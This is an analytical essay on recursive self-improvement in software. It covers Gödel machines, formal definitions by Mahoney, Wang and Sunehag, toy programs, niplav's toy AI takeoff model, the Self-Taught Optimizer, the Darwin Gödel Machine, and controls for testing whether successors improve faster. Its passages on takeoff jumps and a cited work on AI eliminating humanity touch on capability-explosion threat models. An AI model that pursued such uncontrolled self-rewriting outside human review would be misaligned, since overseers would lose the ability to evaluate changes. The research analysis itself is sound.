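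One way to detect improvement is to copy the program's state at different times and score each copy as a new agent. In the example, a copy made after the rewrite always guesses 2. Compared with the original program, its value rises from 0.35 to 0.64 with the biased coins but falls from 0.50 to 0.25 with fair coins. The average rises from 0.42 to 0.45 if the two games count equally, but falls from 0.45 to 0.38 if fair coins count double. A program that has adapted well to its own environment can therefore score lower across many environments.

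The other way is to count computation. That is the only way to detect a rewrite that leads to the same actions in half the time, because the original and rewritten agents have the same Υ even when they are scored as separate copies.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) presents essentially the fixed-score argument as a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrote itself and then solved the problem, the rewriting would be part of its solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all.

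A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose the limit is a million steps per problem, and the program needs ten million. It uses 900,000 steps to write a successor that needs 500,000. Writing and running the successor takes 1.4 million steps, which is too many for the first problem, but the successor can solve every later problem of this kind within the limit.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth its cost. It has four main parts:

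- The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm.
- The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, the cost of each instruction, and whatever the designers know about the environment.
- The proof searcher derives theorems from the axioms.
- A candidate rewrite, called *switchprog*, can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

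The machine's utility is its expected total reward from now until the end of its life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine and Env the state of the environment. Time counts elementary hardware operations instead of interaction cycles, so every step spent on a proof uses up part of the machine's life. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher tries programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. It divides its time among them as in Levin search.
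2. A built-in check looks for a target theorem, which states that running the proposed rewrite at a particular time gives higher utility than continuing with the present software.
3. If that time has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and runs the rewrite.

Suppose the solver earns a reward of 1 every 100 steps. A rewrite would take 10,000 steps and let it earn 1 every 50 steps, and no other rewrite is available. With 500,000 steps left, rewriting raises the future reward from 5,000 to 9,800. With 15,000 steps left, it lowers the reward from 150 to 100. The rewrite is worthwhile only if more than 20,000 steps remain.

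In Schmidhuber's example, the initial solver is AIXItl, and repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. AIXItl would first go through its enormous setup phase, but suitable axioms allow a short proof that it is better to stop the setup and press the lever.

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal, in the sense that adopting it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. Continuing with the present software includes continuing the search, so its utility already includes all the rewrites the searcher would find later, including any better ones that adopting the current rewrite might prevent. This is the fixed-score argument again, applied to utility instead of Υ.

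"Globally optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares a rewrite only with what the machine's current proof searcher would do later under the same axioms. Suppose one rewrite would bring a total reward of 5,000 and another 9,000, but finding even the shortest proof for the better one would take longer than the machine's lifetime. The machine can then adopt the worse rewrite, and it still counts as globally optimal.

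### Improvements without a proof

Gödel showed that every consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore even a large improvement if it cannot prove the benefit. Schmidhuber concedes that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove a target theorem, and that with limited resources it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long.

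He replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, people cannot do much about it either. This underrates testing, since engineers regularly adopt changes that work well in trials without proof. Later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, reviewed in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), select rewrites by benchmark results instead of proofs.

The optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove about itself. If they are inconsistent, every statement has a proof, including a target theorem for a rewrite that erases the whole program.

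A related problem is that the machine cannot justify switching to a new proof searcher with the same axioms by proving that everything the new searcher proves is true. Yampolskiy points to Löb's theorem, under which a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. The machine needs a different argument, for example that the new searcher finds the same proofs in fewer steps.

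A rewrite can be provably useful without leading to further improvement. A Gödel machine might speed up its solver but leave the searcher as slow as before. It might even delete the searcher, if it could prove that the steps saved were worth more than any future rewrite.

### "Better at getting better"

Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels. Self-modification only changes a program's code, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Self-improvement makes the program better at its task, usually with diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement also makes the program better at improving itself.

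Yampolskiy illustrates diminishing returns with a program that optimises other programs for speed. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% more efficient in the first round, 3% in the second, and soon no more efficient at all. If those figures are reductions in running time, the first two rounds together would cut it to about 78% of the original.

His definition excludes buying more memory, because more memory of the same type does not make a system better at improving itself. Designing a faster type of memory would count. He also expects truly recursive improvements to grow more substantial over time. But he gives no unit for measuring these improvements, and he acknowledges that a change usually brings losses as well as gains, as when a program gets better at chess and worse at poker.

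Wenyi Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, supplies a unit. The definition starts with a finite set of programs that can generate one another and a score for each, where lower is better. The current program generates a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate has a lower score. This repeats until some stopping condition holds. One natural score is the expected number of attempts needed to reach the best program. In an example with four programs, p₁ is the best:

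| Program | What it generates | Expected attempts to reach p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | (already the best) | 0 |
| p₂ | p₁ (75%) or p₃ (25%) | 1.33 |
| p₃ | Any of the four (25% each) | 2.67 |
| p₄ | p₂ (58%) or itself (42%) | 3.06 |

If p₃ kept generating candidates until p₁ appeared, it would need four attempts on average. It needs only 2.67 because it can switch to p₂, which is more likely to generate p₁. The scores and the allowed replacements depend on each other. Wenyi Wang avoids this circularity by starting from p₁ and adding the other programs in order of their distance from it.

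The score counts attempts, regardless of how long each one takes. Wenyi Wang admits that calculating the scores takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The definition therefore describes an efficient process but doesn't provide an efficient way to run it.

### Sunehag's criterion

Sunehag treats making a better system as a task that itself takes work, and applies his notion of grasp to it. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

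- The producer contributes causally to its successor. Changing some part of the producer changes how the successor comes about, and merely copying that part into the successor is not enough.
- The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer, or a larger improvement with the same work.

Recursive self-improvement is a chain of such rounds that all use the same evaluator, system boundary and rule for counting work. The evaluator measures each improvement relative to the system that made it.

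Reaching a fixed score with less work is not enough to meet this standard. Suppose a system solves 50% of the problems in a test. It uses 10 units of work to make a successor that solves 70%, and that successor uses 15 units to make one that solves 90%. The first successor reaches 90% with 15 units, compared with 25 for the original system, but it started closer to 90%. It needed 15 units to gain 20 points, while the original system needed 10, so it is worse at improving even though it scores higher on the test.

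The evaluator decides which improvements count as comparable. The first step also removed 40% of the errors, reducing the error rate from 50% to 30%. To remove 40% of the remaining errors, the successor would have to go from 70% to 82%. If each point between 70% and 90% takes the same amount of work, this takes 9 units, fewer than the 10 its producer used. The successor therefore fails when the evaluator counts points but passes when the evaluator counts the share of errors removed.

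Wenyi Wang's score measures the distance to a fixed target, so it can rank programs differently from Sunehag's criterion. It ranks p₃ above p₄, but p₃ needs two attempts on average to lower its score by at least 1.33, while p₄ needs only 1.72.

Sunehag shows that a very simple program can meet his criterion. A catalogue lists all 16 four-bit words in an arbitrary order. To find 0000, the program splits the list by the first bit, then splits the group that begins with 0 by the second bit, and so on. It keeps all the groups, so a later search for 1000 can start from the group that begins with 1.

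| Round | Word | Catalogue bits read | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 30 | 735 |
| 2 | 1000 | 14 | 598 |
| 3 | 1100 | 6 | 525 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 484 |

Each round improves the program by the same amount, because it lets the program find two more words within a budget of 37 instructions. Each round also takes less work than the one before. This reduction comes from the program's own earlier work, since round 2 takes 735 instructions again if someone undoes the first division from round 1.

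The program changes only its index, never its code. Sunehag chose the order of the words so that each search would help the next. *Re: A model of RSI*, a 2008 mailing-list reply about a small program by Matt Mahoney, argues that program and data are not substantially different, so a program only appears to rewrite itself. Sunehag's criterion doesn't depend on that distinction, because it measures how much work the next improvement takes, whether new code or new data reduces that work.

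### How often the work can fall

For a fixed improvement, the work cannot keep falling forever. Suppose work comes in whole steps, every successful run takes at least one step, and the first system needs w₀ steps. Each strict reduction saves at least one step, so after k reductions the work is at most w₀ − k. It must still be at least 1, which gives

k ≤ w₀ − 1

With w₀ = 735, there can be at most 734 reductions, or at most 62 if each must save at least 10% to count. For an improvement that starts at 10^18 steps, there can be at most 393 reductions of at least 10%.

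The bound applies only while the size of the improvement and the length of the permitted input stay the same. Successors could make larger and larger improvements within the same budget, and each could still count as a recursive gain. The bound also doesn't limit how capable the systems become. If each improvement doubles the speed at some task, 62 improvements multiply that speed by about 4.6 × 10^18. A system that needs only one step per improvement can't reduce that number further, but it could keep making improvements at that rate.

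### What a closed program can gain by running

An objection from information theory applies to closed systems. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without an outside test to select among them and without outside information about how to improve. Suppose such a program P₁ writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no randomness. Anyone with P₁ and the number n can reconstruct the n-th program by running the process, so

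K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

where c is a constant. A typical number near a million takes about 20 bits to specify, plus a few bits to mark where it ends. After a million generations, the program therefore contains hardly more algorithmic information than it started with. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Mahoney that the gain grows at most like log n, and takes it to mean that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

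Yampolskiy also mentions a stronger claim, that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. This is not strictly true, because a short program that lists all possible programs will eventually output very complex ones. But that program would have to output around 2^1,000 others to reach a typical program of 1,000 bits.

The limit restricts what a program can learn. Ignoring constants, Legg's theorem about predictors implies that a closed 1,000-bit predictor could not learn every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits, even after rewriting itself a million times. A program that receives percepts, training data or experimental results is no longer closed, and each unpredictable bit it stores can raise its complexity by up to one bit.

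A closed program can still become faster. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post, reduces the objection to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate, and replies that the new machine can run much faster than the simulation. In Sunehag's search for a 30-bit string, for example, the first search can take more than a billion tests, but a program that stores the answer needs only one test the next time. Storing the answer hardly changes the program's Kolmogorov complexity, but it gives the program's state greater logical depth. The slow growth law still applies, so the program has to do the long calculation before it can benefit from the result.

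Whether extra speed makes a system more intelligent depends on the definition, as with the two chess programs that always play the same moves. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, distinguishes speed from the limits of what a system can learn, since a faster computer can compute the same functions as a slower one. But Hall also imagines a human-level AI that runs 1,000 times as fast as a person and produces a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall finds it difficult not to consider such an AI more powerful than a human.

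### Less work and less time

Even if successive improvements take more work, they can arrive sooner. This happens when people and machines do more work per day, or when a project shifts work from a slow resource to a fast one. Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately. If an improvement takes h hours of human work and m units of machine work, and the project can do at most a hours and b units per day, it takes at least

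max(h / a, m / b) days

The project reaches this minimum only if both kinds of work can proceed at full speed in parallel. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hours of human work and 10 units of machine work available each day:

| Improvement | Human hours | Machine units | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 20 | 10 days |
| Second | 500 | 40 | 5 days |
| Third | 250 | 80 | 8 days |

The second improvement takes half as long as the first, although it needs twice as much machine work. By the third, the number of machines limits the speed of progress. If the laboratory doubled its machines, the third would take 4 days, but it would still need four times as much machine work as the first. Faster progress therefore doesn't show that the systems have become more efficient at improving themselves. Sunehag cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that found research effort rising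 while research productivity fell across a range of industries.

The result also depends on where the system boundary is drawn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers working together, and does not require one AI to rewrite itself. Yampolskiy doubts that a team of people and AI can count as self-improving while the people stay the same. Sunehag includes researchers and agents in the system, and allows the boundary to extend to outside programmers whose code is used in training. A laboratory that leaves these programmers out may appear to need less work for each improvement when it has only moved the work outside the boundary.

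Needing less computation for each improvement doesn't guarantee faster progress. If the next improvement needs half as much computation as the last one, but the laboratory cuts its daily computation to a quarter, the next improvement takes twice as long when computation is the bottleneck.

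## What small self-modifying programs can and cannot test

A toy program is a small, fully specified program that someone builds to show or test a claim about self-improvement. Arguments about self-improvement often combine four claims that need separate evidence:

1. A program can make a successor that is better at making successors.
2. This can continue without information from outside.
3. The gains grow from round to round instead of fading.
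4. Large AI systems will behave in the same way.

### A compiler that compiles itself

An optimising compiler translates source code into machine code and rearranges the result so that it runs faster. If its authors wrote it in the language it translates, it can also translate itself:

1. An older compiler without optimisation translates the new compiler's source code into binary A. A contains all the optimising routines, but its own machine code is slow.
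2. A translates the same source code in 100 seconds and produces binary B, which is optimised.
3. B translates the same source code in 70 seconds and produces binary C.

C is identical to B because A and B compute the same function from source code to machine code and therefore return the same output for the same input. Every later round also takes 70 seconds and produces B again.

Here the compiler rewrites its own machine code, nobody judges the result, and the resource measured is running time. The second step takes 100 seconds and saves 30 seconds on each later translation, so by the fourth it has saved more time than it took. B does the same job as A in 30% less time but has no further improvements to make. The example shows that a program that speeds itself up once may not be able to do so again.

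A second gain is possible if the compiler's speed affects its output. Suppose the compiler tries different arrangements of the code for 100 seconds and keeps the fastest. B can try about 43% more arrangements than A, and one of the extra ones may be faster. That would produce a pattern like the one in Yampolskiy's example, where a gain of 20% is followed by one of 3%.

According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that if you take a process that is good at developing other processes and turn it on itself, you should "either see it flatline ..." (slang for explosive growth). Some arithmetic supports this. If the first gain is 20 points and each gain is a tenth of the one before, the total never exceeds 22.2 points. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the one before, the fiftieth gain is more than 2,100 points. Progress stays steady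 only if the ratio between successive gains is very close to 1. But that ratio can change. Sunehag describes an S-shaped pattern in which a new method develops slowly, then supports rapid progress, and then yields smaller gains as its opportunities run out.

### Mahoney's definitions

In September 2008, Matt Mahoney announced a self-improving program and a draft paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, that defined the term. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, reports the definitions, which are roughly as follows:

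- A program P receives a time limit t as its input and runs for t steps. Its output P(t) is a natural number, or 0 if it has not finished.
- A goal G gives each output a score. P has the goal G if, from some point on, more time never lowers its score and always raises it eventually.
- Q improves on P if both have the goal G and Q scores higher than P with the same time limit.
- With the special input −1, a program outputs the code of another program. P₁ is recursively self-improving if it starts an endless chain in which each program outputs the next and each improves on the last.

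A very simple program meets these conditions. Let the score be the output itself, so that larger numbers are better. Given a time limit t, program Pᵢ outputs i × t. Given −1, it outputs a copy of itself with i increased by one. With a limit of 1,000 steps, P₁ scores 1,000, P₂ scores 2,000, and the millionth program scores a billion. (This ignores time limits too short for the multiplication.)

This chain can continue indefinitely without outside information or an outside judge to select the successors. But P₂ is no better than P₁ at making a successor, since both only copy themselves and add one to a number. Recursive self-improvement usually means that each program is better at making improvements than the one before, but these definitions only require it to be better at the goal.

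Peter de Blanc described a similar machine in the mailing-list discussion that Mahoney started that June. It copies itself and raises a model number in each copy. The line of copies never ends, so some must have greater algorithmic complexity than the original, but a higher model number does not make any of them more capable.

Mahoney called his program "rather trivial". Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, to illustrate the objection that a program only appears to rewrite itself. A program that solves the puzzle keeps a changing list of the remaining moves, and someone could mistake that list for the program itself. Mahoney agreed, and conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program that does better with more time.

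*Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy* makes a related point. Programmers often write AI systems in languages such as LISP or Prolog and store the goals and some of the algorithms as data, so such a system might improve itself recursively without changing any of its code.

Mahoney then tried to exclude improvement that depends on outside information. He required the agents that carry out the improvement to know the goal from the start and be able to test their own progress towards it. He therefore excluded machine learning, education and evolution, but included the computer-aided design of faster computers and genetic engineering for larger brains. The two examples he included don't fit the rule very well, because both depend on information that was not available at the start. Chip designers learn from measurements of real chips, and genetic engineers would have to find out which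 changes work.

In Denis's proposal, a general problem solver would first find the shortest program that specifies a solution, then convert it into one that fits the available time and memory. Denis proposed defining self-improvement as carrying out these steps with less time and memory. Denis expected that applying the general procedure to itself would take far too much time and memory, and suggested restricting it to the kinds of problem that actually occur.

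### Wang's simulation

Wang also simulated the process of replacing a program whenever it generates one with a lower score, and tested how the expected number of attempts grows with the number of programs to search. Each "program" in the simulation is just a list of probabilities for generating the others and contains no code.

Wang created ten random sets of programs at each size, from 2 to 2^20 (about a million). In each set, the first program generated every program with equal probability, and each of the others drew from its own random selection of 10 to 100 programs. The expected number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the set's size, with a straight line accounting for 98.3% of the variation. In 100 runs on one of the largest sets, the process found the best program every time. Guessing with the first program alone would take about a million attempts on average.

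The number of attempts leaves out the largest computation, in which the simulation scores every program before the search starts. Wang's method needs on the order of n log n + m operations, where n is the number of programs and m is the number of possible steps from one program to another. For 2^20 programs with an average of 55 possible successors, that is about 80 million operations. Checking every program once to find the best would take only about a million checks.

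The scores also supply most of the information, because they show whether each candidate is closer to the target. Someone who has them has already solved the search problem. The simulation shows that switching to better generators can find a rare program quickly when such scores are available. Because it relies on them, it provides no evidence that a program can keep improving without outside information.

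Even the logarithm depends on the random connections between programs. Suppose instead that the programs stand in a row with the best one at the end, and each can generate only its two neighbours. The first program can still generate any of them. In a set of 2^20, it needs about 1,024 attempts to land within 1,024 places of the best program. On average, 512 places then remain, and each takes two attempts, which brings the total to about 2,048. This total grows with the square root of the size of the set.

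Wang suggests replacing the calculated scores with tests in which each program designs other programs for tasks whose results are easy to evaluate. These tests could be noisy or biased, and Wang leaves open how the process would behave with imperfect scores.

### A landscape with sudden jumps

In 2020, niplav, in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, asked whether an AI that searches for better versions of itself would improve in sudden jumps. The model represents possible algorithms as points on a grid, with a number at each point for the algorithm's quality. A method for drawing artificial mountain ranges supplies the numbers. The AI starts at a random point and repeats these steps:

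1. Outside growth raises the AI's resources by 0.1%.
2. The AI's intelligence becomes the quality at its current point, or 1 if that is higher, multiplied by its resources.
3. It moves to the best neighbouring point if that point is better than its own.
4. It examines every point within a certain distance and moves to the best one. The distance increases with its intelligence.

Nothing in the model rewrites any code. The grid gives the exact quality of each point, so the AI never misjudges a successor. Time steps are the only resource the model tracks, and a search takes one step however many points it covers. On a one-dimensional grid, an AI with an intelligence of 10 examines about 200 points per step, and one with an intelligence of 200 examines about 80,000. (According to the post, the searched region grows with the cube of intelligence, but in the code it grows with the square.) If each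 examined point counted as a unit of work, the second search would take 400 times as much work as the first.

The jumps happen because outside growth gradually widens the AI's search until it reaches a higher point. Suppose the AI is at a peak of quality 20 on a one-dimensional grid, and the nearest higher point has quality 200 and is 500 places away. At first, the AI can search only 400 places in each direction. After about 112 steps, growth has raised its intelligence to 22.4, which is enough to reach the higher point, and its intelligence rises tenfold at once. If the higher point were 5,000 places away, the jump would come after about 1,260 steps. If it were 50,000 places away, the jump would not happen within the 2,048 steps of a run, because outside growth multiplies the AI's resources by only about 7.7 in that time.

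Without outside growth, the AI would be stuck as soon as one search found nothing better, because every later search would cover the same points. It would have reached a fixed point, like the self-compiling compiler. The late jumps in this model are therefore not evidence for improvement in a closed system.

niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, the largest with about 43 million points. Nine runs had jumps after the first step: four had one jump, four had two and one had three. One of the jumps made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. In another run, the quality of the AI's algorithm rose from 11 to 246 in the first few steps and then stopped, leaving only the 0.1% growth from outside.

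Jumps seemed to come later and be larger on bigger grids, but the run with the most dimensions had two early, medium-sized ones. niplav also notes that one run is probably invalid. The landscape may also be misleading because it gives most points moderate values, whereas niplav thinks most possible algorithms are useless and a few are excellent. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorsed the post very much and wanted to repeat the analysis with many more runs.

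The model disproves the general claim that smooth growth in resources must lead to smooth growth in capability. It can't show how likely jumps in capability are outside the model, since their timing and size depend on the shape of the landscape.

### Changing the order of the tasks

Sunehag's catalogue search, which meets his criterion for recursive self-improvement over four requests, has a more complete account of the computation it uses than the other toy programs do. If every search had taken 735 instructions, as the first did, the four would have taken 2,940 in total. With the program's index, they take 2,342, about 20% fewer.

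The fall in work depends on the order of the requests. The same program reads the following numbers of catalogue bits if the words come in a different order:

| Round | Sunehag's order | Bits read | Different order | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 30 | 0000 | 30 |
| 2 | 1000 | 14 | 0010 | 2 |
| 3 | 1100 | 6 | 0100 | 6 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 1000 | 14 |

Both orders take 52 bits in total, and in both, each search leaves two more words ready for immediate use. In the second order, the same improvement takes more reading each time after the second round. An observer who saw only the last three rounds would conclude that the program was getting better at improving in the first order and worse in the second.

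The catalogue search is still a valid example of a program whose earlier work reduces the resources needed for its next improvement. But it needs a new request each round and has only 16 words to find, so it provides little evidence about long chains of improvement or growing gains.

### Programs that call a language model

Some newer systems rewrite real code using a language model. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented the Self-Taught Optimizer, which starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, uses a language model to generate several possible improvements, and returns the version with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each version by how well it improved other programs, which is close to the kind of test Wang had suggested.

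The improvers got better on average over successive rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but they got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. Zelikman and colleagues also took an improver developed on one task and tested it on five others. Solutions to a logic puzzle called 3SAT scored about 21% with the original improver and about 75% with the new one. On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, which concerns placing facilities efficiently, the score rose only from about 21% to 22%.

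This is better evidence than the toy programs provide that a program can make a successor that is better at improving programs, because the researchers measured that ability on new tasks. Zelikman and colleagues did not consider the system full recursive self-improvement because the language model itself never changed. People also supplied the tasks and the scoring rules.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. Agents from a growing archive modify their own software, but the language model again stays the same. The system then tests the modified agents on coding benchmarks. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

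These scores measure how well the agents solve coding problems. They do not directly measure how well the agents improve themselves, but changing an agent's software is also a coding problem, so better coders could well be better at it. A control experiment provides indirect evidence for this, since progress was smaller when the original agent wrote all the modifications than when improved agents wrote them.

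The Darwin Gödel Machine would not satisfy the conditions that Mahoney set for a model of self-improvement, because it selects changes using outside benchmarks. Its language model also contains a vast amount of information from human text and code, so the system is far from closed.

Higher scores could also come from more computation. Sunehag distinguishes a change in the work budget, which moves a system along the same performance curve, from training that changes the curve. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving any problem in one attempt. If it makes three independent attempts and a reliable test picks out a correct answer, it solves 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A rewrite that only adds two attempts would more than double the score while tripling the work. Real problems differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would usually help less. To know how much of a gain comes from better methods,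 we need to compare the old and new agents with the same budget.

### From a small program to a large system

A single small program can prove that something is possible, refute a claim about all programs, or show that a definition is too loose, as Pᵢ does for Mahoney's. Its size doesn't matter for these purposes, but it does matter when someone uses the program's growth rate to predict that of a large AI system, because the program's author chose the goal, the evaluator and the set of possible successors.

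The author's choice of equation can have the same effect. Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, starts with a model in which capability c grows in proportion to effort e, at a constant rate. Suppose that the rate is 0.1, and that capability starts at 1. Two variations on this model lead to very different results:

| Assumption | Growth per unit of time | Capability after 50 units |
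|---|---|---|
| Effort stays at 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Effort equals capability | 0.1 × c | 148 |
| Effort equals capability, but its return falls with the square of capability | 0.1 / c | 3.3 |

All three models are simple, and two of them include a system that helps improve itself. Their results differ because their assumed returns on effort differ, and the actual return is what is in dispute.

Toy programs with exact evaluators also leave out many difficulties that a large system might face. Yampolskiy worries that harmless-looking bugs could accumulate over generations until the program fails or misjudges its successors. He also points out that a system would need to test intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do. Suppose one candidate in ten is a real improvement, and a test accepts every good candidate but also 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, it would accept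 10 good ones and 9 bad ones. If a process adopted every accepted candidate, almost half of its changes would make it worse or no better. niplav's AI never has this problem because its evaluator is exact.

Some limits of toy programs may also not apply to large systems. A catalogue of 16 words soon has nothing left to index, and a compiler with fixed source code can't invent a new optimisation. In the same mailing-list discussion, Stuart Armstrong told Mahoney that the main weakness of his own crude model was that people are much smarter than such models. A simple program's failure to improve therefore doesn't show that a capable system would fail too.

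Large AI projects also receive a constant supply of new work from outside. According to Sunehag, current models help people write useful code and prepare training tasks for later models, while people direct, test and review the work to help determine which results to keep. Some of the code then becomes training data. He cites GitHub's report of 7.38 billion commits, or saved code changes, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. In this process the language model changes from one generation to the next, unlike in the Self-Taught Optimizer or the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the people, machines and data involved also increase, which could account for faster progress.

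### Controls for a useful test

Defenders of toy models can reply that the models don't need to predict a growth rate. Hines thought that concrete models would help people say exactly where they disagreed, and hoped that critics would offer equally specific alternatives. niplav invited sceptics to change the code and find conditions in which no jumps occur.

This is a good reason to build toy models, provided the claim being tested names a mechanism. Suppose someone claims that jumps occur because a more intelligent AI can search more widely. In niplav's model, we could keep the search distance fixed and see whether the late jumps disappear. We could also count every point the AI examines as work and see whether the jumps still look sudden when plotted against work. If the mechanism fails even in a model built to favour it, its supporters have to revise the claim. If it works, we would still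 need to measure a large system to find out whether it has the same mechanism.

A test of whether a successor is better at improving needs at least four controls:

- **An equal budget.** The original system and its successor get the same amount of computation, memory and outside information for the next improvement. Otherwise, a successor could win just by making more attempts.
- **An unmodified baseline.** The original system also keeps working on its own for as long as the chain of successors runs. If it makes the same progress, the rewriting has contributed nothing.
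- **Held-out tasks.** The final test uses tasks that played no part in selecting the successors. Sunehag notes that a language model may recall test answers it has already seen, or may have learned a method that saves work on many tasks. Only the second would help with new improvements.
- **The cost of evaluation.** The total includes the work of testing every candidate, including those that the system rejects. Leaving this out makes Wang's search look far cheaper than it is.

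Counting the work spent on testing can change the conclusion even when the successor is better. Suppose the original system needs 100 units of work to improve a new program to a given standard, and its successor needs 70. Writing the successor and its rejected rivals took 150 units, and testing them took 450. The successor saves 30 units per program, so it takes 5 programs to make up for the work of writing alone, but 20 to make up for both writing and testing.

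Passing such a test once supports only the claim that a program can make a successor that is better at improving. To test whether the gains grow, researchers would have to repeat the measurement over several generations, with the same tasks and rule for counting work. To test whether improvement can continue without outside information, they would also have to stop supplying new data, new tasks and human corrections after the first generation.
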